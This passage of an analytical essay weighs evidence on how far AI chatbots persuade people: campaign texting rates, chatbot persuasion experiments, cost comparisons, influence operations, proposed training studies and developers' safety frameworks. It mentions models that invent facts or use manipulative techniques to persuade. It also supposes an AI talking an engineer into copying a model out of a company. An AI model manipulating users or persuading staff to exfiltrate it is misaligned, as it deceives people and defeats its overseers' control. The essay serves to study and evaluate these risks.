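Tadepalli's main example of a chatbot in use is a campaign that texted voters, only 1.7% of whom responded. The figure comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. His team sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients had a conversation with the chatbot. Tadepalli adds that only 10 to 20% of those people stayed for an hour or more, but that figure comes from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political and isn't about Parsi's campaign. Santalucia's firm had sent over 3 million texts for its clients and counted over 35,000 conversations.

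For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought ads from Meta, Facebook's owner, including one that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 102 wrote to the chatbot at least once and 73 at least twice. This result has been repeated as only 73 of about 8,000 people agreeing to discuss politics with an AI, but most of the others simply scrolled past the ad, and many may not have noticed it.

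| Attempt | Texts sent or people who saw the ad | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political | over 3 million | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Meta ad offering $1 | 8,253 | 73 (at least two messages) | 0.9% |

These shares show how many people respond to a message they didn't ask for, and the AI may have had little to do with that. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), says a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when someone replies. A low reply rate therefore doesn't measure how persuasive the chatbot is, because about 98% of the people on the list never exchanged messages with it. This is what Tadepalli means when he says that AI can't make people listen.

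The reply rate might also be the easiest part of the chain to improve by repeated training, because a firm can see who replied without using a questionnaire. Detecting a rise from 1.7% to 2% would take about 32,000 texts for each version of the opening message, with the same 5% threshold and 80% chance of success as in the earlier calculations. Three million texts would be enough for more than 40 such comparisons. The opening that gets the most replies may well be misleading, such as a text that seems to come from an acquaintance.

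The firms' own figures need some care because they are also sales material. Santalucia told KERA News that 5 to 10% of people respond to texts and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more. Vector had sent 2.5 million texts at the time, which would mean 125,000 to 250,000 people responded, but he counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The numbers fit if a "conversation" means an exchange of about ten texts. He later told CBS News that 10 to 20% was the share of people who stay for at least an hour. An hour of texting can include long gaps when nobody is reading.

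People may be less willing to start a conversation if they know they'd be talking to a machine. In 2024, a company called Civox used an AI voice to make almost 1,000 calls for Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate in Ohio. Diemer recalls in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing the voice describe itself as an AI volunteer. He had no comparison group, and many people hang up on any recorded voice. Even if the label put people off, that would be compatible with the finding that labels don't make AI messages less persuasive, because a label could reduce the number of people who have a conversation without changing its effect on those who do.

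### How far a conversation moves a voter

Most of the experiments described so far were about policies, which many people have never thought much about. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's choice of candidate shortly before real elections. CBS News reports that 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. They knew it was an AI, and the median conversation lasted about six minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris when it talked about policy, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump.

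The effects were larger elsewhere. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, the chatbots moved opinion by 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*. By comparison, professionally made video ads move people by about 4.5 points on policy issues. The American effect on views of candidates was small, probably because voters had been hearing about Trump for years and had mostly made up their minds. This supports Simon's claim that changing a settled view is hard, even when people are willing to talk.

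A shift of a few points can still change some votes. Wilkins reports in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds* that the Harris chatbot changed the voting intention of about one participant in 21, and the Trump chatbot about one in 35. At those rates, Parsi's 400 conversations would have changed between 11 and 19 intended votes. These are intentions after six minutes with a chatbot, and people may vote differently in the polling booth.

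### What the chain adds up to

The table combines these figures for a campaign in which 1.7% of the people texted have a conversation, assuming everyone else's opinion stays the same.

| Effect of a conversation | Points per listener | Average across everyone texted |
|---|---|---|
| As in the comparisons with expert humans | 12.9 | 0.22 |
| The same, about ten months later | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 9.7 | 0.16 |
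| Choice of US presidential candidate | 2.3 to 4 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

This campaign would gain much more from a more willing audience than from a more persuasive AI. If the AI became twice as persuasive, the first figure would rise from 0.22 to 0.44 points. If ten times as many people replied, it would rise to 2.2 points. To move the whole list by 5 points with conversations as persuasive as those in the expert comparisons, the campaign would have to get about 39% of the people on it to have one.

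The calculation combines figures from two very different groups, so it is only a rough estimate. The 1.7% were West Virginians who answered a text from a candidate. The 12.9 points come from paid British volunteers who discussed policies that debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. People who answer a candidate's text may already support him, so their support can't rise much, or they may oppose him and want to complain. They could also be more curious than their neighbours, which would make them easier to persuade.

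The conversations differed as well. Convos, a firm that supplies chatbots to campaigns, advises them to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Vector has a second bot check each answer, which delays the reply. A chatbot that sends short texts lacks much of the volume that helped AI beat the debaters, so the third row of the table is probably a better guide to texting than the first.

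The texts may also affect people who don't reply. If an unwanted text made them like the candidate even a quarter of a point less, the campaign would lose more than it gained in the first row.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

A small average effect may still be worth having if it is cheap to produce. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Simon cites this estimate to illustrate how cheap persuasion has become, at least in theory.

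The estimate starts from an experiment in which some Americans talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy. Both raised the share of people who agreed by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer version of Claude did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign ads. The cost of persuading one voter is then

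cost per voter = cost of one viewing or conversation ÷ lasting increase in the share who agree.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways to recruit people to talk to the chatbot. Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, was the cheapest at $2.39 per conversation. A Meta ad that offered $1 cost $2.64 per conversation, and one that offered nothing cost $3.68. Dividing these costs by 0.05, the lasting increase, gives $48, $53 and $74.

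A video ad costs about 5 cents per viewing at election-time prices. Chen and colleagues assumed that an ad keeps only 1% of its effect outside the experiment, where people aren't told to pay attention. Its lasting increase is then 0.0005, so the cost per unit of lasting increase is 5 cents divided by 0.0005, or $100.

The comparison depends almost entirely on that 1%. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive, and used the lowest answer. The median answer, 14%, would cut the cost of the ads to about $7 per voter, far less than the cost of the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot's whole effect survives. If only 14% of it did, the chatbot would cost between $340 and $530 per voter.

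The chatbot would probably lose some of its persuasive effect too. Transcripts suggested that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants may have seen the chatbot as more neutral because it was part of a scientific study. Chen and colleagues chose a low figure for ads because field experiments usually find very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident, but the same caution should apply to chatbots.

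Chen and colleagues conclude that ads are easier to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. If the Meta ad reached half of all American adults and worked as well on them as on the first 8,253, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of video ads on YouTube could reach 42 million people, but would gain only 21,000 votes under the 1% assumption, or about 294,000 under the experts' median of 14%. Their conclusion therefore also depends on how much of the ads' effect persists outside the experiment.

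### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli thinks that if AI were very persuasive in practice, the American midterm elections of November 2026 should have shown it. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, more than 90% of it supporting Republican candidates, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

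We can learn little about chatbots from these ads because none of them was a conversation. In one, Democratic politicians in Greek armour hid inside a Trojan horse. AI made it quicker to produce, but viewers couldn't ask questions or raise objections. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks such ads failed partly because many were absurd, and that true stories told by real people work better.

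Election results are also a poor measure of what the ads did. A party can lose because of the economy or an unpopular president, and nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the ads. A polling error of four points would hide an effect of 0.2 points. Comparing results with polls also misses anyone the ads had persuaded before the pollsters called. The midterms are evidence against a huge effect, since $187 million of advertising that moved voters by ten points would probably have left some trace, but a small effect would look the same as none.

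Few campaigns had used conversational AI for long. KERA News reports that Convos started in 2025 and worked with ten campaigns that year. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that by July. Campaigns that used chatbots weren't always trying to persuade voters. Parsi wanted voters to feel that someone was listening, and planned to have human volunteers phone them afterwards. Convos' system rates each voter's support from 0 to 100, and Parsi personally called people rated as strongly opposed to him. Used this way, a chatbot could help a campaign choose whom to call, and any votes gained would come from the human conversation.

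Some voters also seem to prefer a chatbot. Jessica Alter, whose group Tech for Campaigns supports Democrats, told CBS News that chatbots may reach people who don't want to talk to a stranger at the door. Santalucia described a woman who texted with one of his firm's agents for 30 to 45 minutes, knowing it was a "digital assistant". She told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. This is a single story from someone who sells the product, but it suggests that a reply rate of 1 or 2% can include a few people who become deeply involved.

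### Influence operations without an audience

Governments that run covert propaganda campaigns have fewer scruples than most candidates, and they can run thousands of accounts at once. If AI were enough to win an audience, they should be among the first to benefit. Tadepalli points to the reports OpenAI has published since 2024 on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report described five operations and rated their spread on the six-level Breakout Scale. None scored above 2, meaning that none gained much of a following among real people. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

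This fits an older argument about misinformation. Before the 2024 elections, the newsletter AI Snake Oil predicted that AI would make false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. Its later article, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found no intention to deceive in half of them. For each of the others, it estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

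The evidence on influence operations has its own gaps. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and its reports wouldn't include a careful operator who used another company's model. The five early operations also used much weaker models than those available now. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes newer cases in which Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine, and a former editor of a Russian state outlet in Moldova used it to produce articles. She concludes that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion remains in question.

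Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind but has no measurement of their effect. Most of these operations published posts hoping strangers would read them. Like the midterm ads, they show how hard it is to win attention but give little evidence of how well AI persuades once someone is talking to it.

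### When people start the conversation themselves

A chatbot that people already use has none of these difficulties in getting attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* calls such users a "captive audience". Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, they can close the window, but they have less reason to stop reading than someone who gets an unwanted text.

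An assistant can therefore be much less persuasive than a campaign's chatbot and still have the same overall effect. Suppose a tenth of its users ask it about a proposed tax over a year, and its answers move them by 2 points. The average shift across all its users is 0.2 points, about the same as in the first row of the earlier table, although each conversation has less than a sixth of the effect. The assistant also reaches these users without anyone paying for ads or text messages.

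However, most of these people come with their own question. Someone who wants a recipe hasn't agreed to discuss tax, and an assistant that kept raising the subject would soon annoy them. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist quoted in Science News, imagines a subtler approach, in which a person asks about dinner and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Such a remark is easy to miss, but it contains no argument, and the experiments give no reason to expect it to have a large effect.

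People who ask an assistant about politics are easier to influence, because the assistant chooses the facts. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* describes a test by a political consultant during the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. The consultant asked Google's AI what the Republican candidate, Jack Ciattarelli, would do about healthcare, and it cited none of his own pages. Its sources included a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed his opponent. The consultant blames the way Ciattarelli's website was built. A voter could have been given his opponents' account of his policy even though nobody had told the AI to favour either side. One search can't show how common this is, and the consultant had an interest in making campaigns worry.

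In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked more systematically for persuasion in ordinary conversations. They took questions from four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations, and had a language model play a user who asked them. Five assistants replied without any instruction to persuade. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked all the replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one technique in all but three of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular comments people wrote on the same posts.

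This is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques is very broad. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of the assistants' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. Encouragement also counts. When a student says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments, an assistant uses persuasive techniques if it mentions how many other people have been depressed and suggests asking the college for help. Most people would call this good advice, and by the definitions used earlier, much of it is rational persuasion. Framing, the second most common technique, appeared in 34.3% of the replies. It can mislead people more easily because it presents the same facts in a more or less favourable light.

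Because the users were simulated, Poungpeth and colleagues can't say whether any of this changes people's minds. They cite earlier studies in which models influenced users' beliefs without being told to. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift political views. Assistants probably influence many of the people who ask them for advice, as any adviser does, but it is much less clear that they push people in a consistent direction. If one user hears a slightly better case for a tax and another hears a slightly worse one, both may be influenced without any change in overall public opinion.

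### Talking to the same chatbot again

Regular users also come back, unlike the participants in these experiments. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people learn to trust them and grow attached to them. They note that maintaining such long relationships would be expensive for a campaign, but this cost hardly matters to a company whose users return anyway.

Repeated conversations can sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, and frequent ones can make it several times larger. Suppose each conversation about the tax moves a user 2 points, and 40% of any change is left after a month, roughly as in the British experiments with GPT-4o. The effect of a single conversation almost disappears by the end of the year. With one conversation a month, the change levels off at about 3.3 points just after each conversation and 1.3 just before the next. With one a week, it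 reaches about 10 points.

The weekly figure is probably too high because it is calculated as if the fiftieth conversation adds as much as the first. By then, the user will have heard most of the arguments. They may also have noticed that the assistant keeps reaching the same conclusion and begun to distrust it, as the quiz-takers did with Claude. A flattering assistant could instead gain their trust over time. Until someone tests repeated conversations, the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from single conversations with strangers, but the people a chatbot could influence most may be those who talk to it every day.

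## Which observations would tell the two views apart

An observation helps settle a dispute only if one side expected it more than the other did. Suppose someone thinks the optimisation argument and the listener argument are equally likely to be right. If an experiment produces a result that was 80% likely under the optimisation argument and 20% likely under the listener argument, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the optimisation argument. A result that was 90% likely under both would leave the odds unchanged, however striking it was.

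Many of the best-known findings don't help tell the two views apart. Under either argument, paid volunteers should shift by about ten points, on average, after one chat about a policy they had seldom thought about, because they had already agreed to listen. AI's win over the elite debaters could be an early sign of continuing improvement, as the optimisation argument implies, or the result of giving willing readers more to read, as the listener argument implies. Low reply rates to campaign texts don't help much either, because the optimisation argument is mainly about what happens once a conversation has started.

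### Where the predictions differ

| Observation | If the optimisation argument is right | If the listener argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on new listeners after each round of training | Keeps growing for many rounds | Levels off after a few rounds |
| Effect on people who are warned, have money at stake and may leave | Drops, then recovers as training continues | Drops to what a trained human achieves and stays there |
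| Success for false conclusions compared with true ones | The gap closes with training | Truth keeps its lead, especially when people can check |
| Costly acts against the listener's interest | Become more common with training | Stay about as rare as with a trained human |
| Repeated contact over months | Effects add up | Effects level off, or reverse as listeners grow wary |
| Listeners' opinion of the change once they know how the AI produced it | Many disown it | Most stand by it |
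| Willingness to engage | Training draws in people who had said they weren't interested | Training makes little difference |

Costly acts matter most here, because they bear directly on overpowering persuasion, provided that researchers record people's wishes beforehand.

The evidence on false conclusions is mixed so far. In 2024, Anthropic compared four ways of instructing Claude and found that the one that let it invent facts and sources was the most persuasive overall. Later experiments with whole conversations found little gain from lying. Researchers could tell the two views apart by measuring whether arguments for false conclusions become more persuasive relative to arguments for true ones as training continues.

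Researchers could tell listeners how the AI persuaded them, then ask whether they stand by their change of mind. If most felt cheated, that would be strong evidence against the idea that they had made up their own minds. If most stood by the change, that would be weaker evidence for the idea, because they might have been persuaded by good reasons or might be unwilling to admit that a machine fooled them.

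Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated contact among their priorities for future research. They also warn that people who wouldn't sign up for such conversations may respond differently from those who did. A paid study can't easily measure willingness to engage, because its participants have already agreed to talk. A company could measure it by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot and counting how many in each group talk to it about a topic they had asked to avoid.

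### A training study with new listeners in every round

The most direct test of the optimisation argument would repeat the training loop, say eight times, starting from one open model. In each round, the model would talk to several thousand paid adults about policy. Researchers would retrain the reward model on the results, use it to train a new version of the persuasive model, and test that version on people who had never taken part. The listeners would have to be human, at least in the tests, because when Anthropic had models judge how persuasive arguments were, their scores didn't correlate well with human judgements.

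In the tests, software would randomly assign each listener to one of five conversation partners.

| Partner | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The newest version | Measures the effect of all the training so far |
| The original model | Reveals whether listeners have changed between rounds |
| A version trained equally long to explain things clearly | Separates training to persuade from training in general |
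| Trained canvassers, in the first and last rounds only | Provide the human benchmark |
| An AI discussing something neutral | Serves as the control |

All the persuaders would write at human length and speed, so that the AI couldn't improve just by writing more. Half of the test topics would never appear in training, to check whether the model had learned something general or only better arguments on the topics it had practised. In a few conversations, the persuader would dispute plain facts. Anthropic did this by showing people arguments against claims such as water freezing at 0°C, and their ratings hardly changed. This is a good check for careless answers but a weaker one for politeness, since people might pretend to be persuaded about a policy to please a researcher, but not about a plain fact.

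Researchers would measure listeners' ratings a week later and the share of listeners who did something they had declined to do beforehand, such as giving part of their fee to the charity they had ranked last. They would also count false claims and manipulative techniques in each round to see what the training rewarded.

The study would need 3,500 listeners in each group to detect a difference of about one point, which comes to 119,000 test conversations over eight rounds. Paying listeners £3 each would cost about £357,000, and paying canvassers £140 an hour would add about £245,000. Training conversations and computing would cost extra, but a government institute or a large company could afford the study.

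A study of this size could easily tell steady gains from gains that halve with each round. Gains that faded after two or three rounds would count against the optimisation argument, but only if the reward model could still predict which replies worked on new people. Otherwise the training would have failed for technical reasons, and the result would be weak evidence about listeners. Both sides should therefore agree in advance how accurate the reward model must be. A steady rise in the share of people who do what they had declined to do, to well above the canvassers' rate, would count against the listener argument. A rise in average ratings wouldn't be enough, because people willing to listen may also be willing to change their minds.

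The main ethical problem is that, if the study succeeds, researchers will have deliberately built a strong persuader. They would need to keep it on isolated computers, avoid subjects such as suicide and medical treatment, and give an outside board the power to end the study. They could also decide beforehand when to stop, for example after the first round in which the model persuades twice as many people to act against their stated wishes as the canvassers do.

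Researchers would have to protect the transcripts too. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute. Transcripts often contain personal details, and anyone who had them together with persuasion scores could use them to train a persuader. Anthropic released all its arguments and scores in 2024, and Dalmiere and colleagues later used them to make a small Llama model more persuasive. But if transcripts are kept secret, outsiders can't check them for manipulation that the original researchers missed. As a compromise, approved researchers could analyse the transcripts on a secure computer without taking copies away.

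### A study that varies leaving, stakes and checking

A different experiment could test which of the listener's defences work. Every participant would receive a sum of money and could keep it or swap it for a lottery ticket worth half as much on average. Only people who stated in writing that they wanted to keep the money would continue. They would then talk to either a person or an AI, knowing which it was and that it would try to persuade them to swap.

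Researchers would then randomly vary three conditions.

| Condition | Stronger defence | Weaker defence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Full fee even if they leave after one message | A bonus for staying 15 minutes |
| Stakes | £50 | £1 |
| Checking | A search engine, an independent AI and ten minutes to use them | No outside help |

These conditions combine in eight ways. In each combination, a third of the listeners would talk to an AI, a third to a trained human persuader, and a third to an AI about something neutral. The AI should be the final version from the training study, because otherwise people could dismiss a failure as the result of too little training.

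The outcome would be the share of people who swap, out of everyone assigned to a group, including those who left at once. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5 and 5% of matched listeners before the final measurement. In two of their experiments the loss was smaller in the AI and control groups, and they had to check that this hadn't produced the AI's lead. Far more people will leave if they can do so without penalty, and leaving is one of the defences under test, so excluding them would hide its effect.

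If a human persuader got 3% of listeners to swap and the AI got 8%, about 320 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 24 groups, the study would need about 7,700 people.

If the AI got 20% of people with all three defences to swap and the human got 3%, that would count strongly against the listener argument. It would count strongly against the optimisation argument if the trained AI did no better than the human in that group, but much better with people who had a reason to stay and no way to check. Results from the other groups would show which defence had worked. For example, if success fell sharply only when people could look things up, a company or regulator would do better to make checking easier than to make chats easier to close.

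Ethics rules let participants withdraw at any time, so researchers can change the cost of leaving but can't forbid it. Researchers should also pay everyone the full amount at the end, whatever they chose. Participants can't know this in advance, because then they would have nothing at stake. The researchers would therefore need permission to deceive them and would have to explain the deception afterwards. Google DeepMind (2026) debriefed participants at the end of its manipulation experiments. Researchers should exclude people with gambling problems, although a real persuader may seek out those very people.

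A test with fifty pounds at stake may not show how people would act with their life savings, and no ethics committee would approve a test that put those at risk. Anthropic also considers it unacceptably dangerous to study persuasion "in the wild" by running AI disinformation campaigns. Evidence about the worst harms will therefore have to come mostly from researchers investigating frauds and accidents after they happen.

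### Rare large effects

A campaign manager can learn most of what he wants to know from an average effect, but an average can hide a dangerously large effect on a few people. Suppose one AI moves every listener by 2 points on a 100-point scale, while another leaves 999 people in 1,000 unmoved and gets the remaining one to do anything it asks. Even if that person moved the full 100 points, the second AI's average effect would be only 0.1 points, one-twentieth of the first's. A study comparing averages would need hundreds of thousands of listeners to detect it. Yet the second AI is the one that might talk an engineer into copying a model out of a company's computers.

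To find such an AI, researchers have to count extreme responses instead of averaging them, and then decide what it means if they find none. Suppose the true rate is *p*. The chance of seeing no cases among *n* independent people is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

If each person gives way with probability *p*, the chance that nobody in a study of *n* people does so falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if nobody gives way, the highest rate that fits the data, with 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

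If an AI persuades no one in 1,000 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an AI that approached the 200 employees in the earlier example would have about a 45% chance of persuading at least one of them. To be confident that this chance was below 1%, researchers would need to see about 60,000 people in a row refuse.

Mistakes make the counting harder. If one person in 200 misreads the question and drags the slider to the wrong end, a study of 1,000 people will contain about five false positives. Distinguishing a rate of 0.6% among the AI's listeners from a rate of 0.5% in a control group would take about 86,000 people in each group. Follow-up interviews would help, as would measuring costly acts, such as giving away £50, that few people do by mistake.

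The study's participants may also differ from the people a persuader would target. One that could choose its targets would look for lonely, ill or resentful people, whom researchers often exclude for their own protection, so its success rate could be far higher than the study suggests. But employees with security training might be harder to persuade than average.

Researchers could learn more from the data they already have by reporting how many people's attitudes shifted by each amount. Anthropic did this in 2024, and most readers in its study shifted by one point or less on a seven-point scale. If every large experiment published these counts for its AI and control groups, others could combine them and begin to put a limit on rare effects, at least for attitudes after one conversation.

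### What developers and regulators test

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has set no level of persuasive ability that would oblige the company to hold back a model. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and describing in its Model Spec how its models should behave.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion hadn't even become a "Research Category", the label for possible severe risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. Those rules can limit harm, but unlike a threshold, they don't require OpenAI to stop if its next model is far more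 persuasive than the last. A ban on campaigning restricts customers, and an investigation begins once someone is suspected of misuse.

OpenAI may change the framework again. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, for reasons related to cyberattacks, not persuasion. On 1 September OpenAI was still using it to classify its Astra model, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which now includes "human agency" among its five central values. Under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully follow it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

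In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a framework (METR, 2025) that refers to the code's safety chapter and covers evaluations, independent assessors, monitoring after release and reports on each model. A later version lists harmful manipulation as one of four primary risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that adopts this framework must determine when a risk becomes unacceptable and apply safeguards. For manipulation, the result depends largely on what the company chooses to measure, because a model might pass a test of average attitude change but fail a test of how many people act against their stated wishes.

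Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", if this could reasonably result in severe additional harm. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

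A lower alert threshold is meant to give early warning. If a model reaches it, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the full threshold and prepares a response. A model that reaches the full threshold needs safeguards and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must then approve its release. DeepMind also recommends protecting such a model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It advises against much costlier security because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

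The rules leave Google DeepMind some leeway. When it judges the risk of a release, it may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company does the same, each can say that its own model adds little risk. The safeguards against manipulation are also required only for external release, so they don't cover a model that manipulates the company's own staff. DeepMind has separate thresholds for models that might undermine human control, which do cover risky internal use. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

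Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold to one model. The test had 610 participants and was similar to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Some participants talked to a model equipped with manipulative techniques, and others read cards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures of opinion and behaviour, but not by significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results did not come near the alert thresholds. The newer model used manipulative techniques more often, with no sign that this made it more effective.

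This is a sensible test of a finished model's typical effect in one sitting. It can't show how much more persuasive someone could make the model by training it further, or what it could do to a person who talks to it every day. It is also too small to rule out rare effects. Of the 610 people, 421 faced the manipulative instructions. Even if none of them had reacted in an extreme way, the true rate could still be about 0.7%, or 7,000 people per million users.
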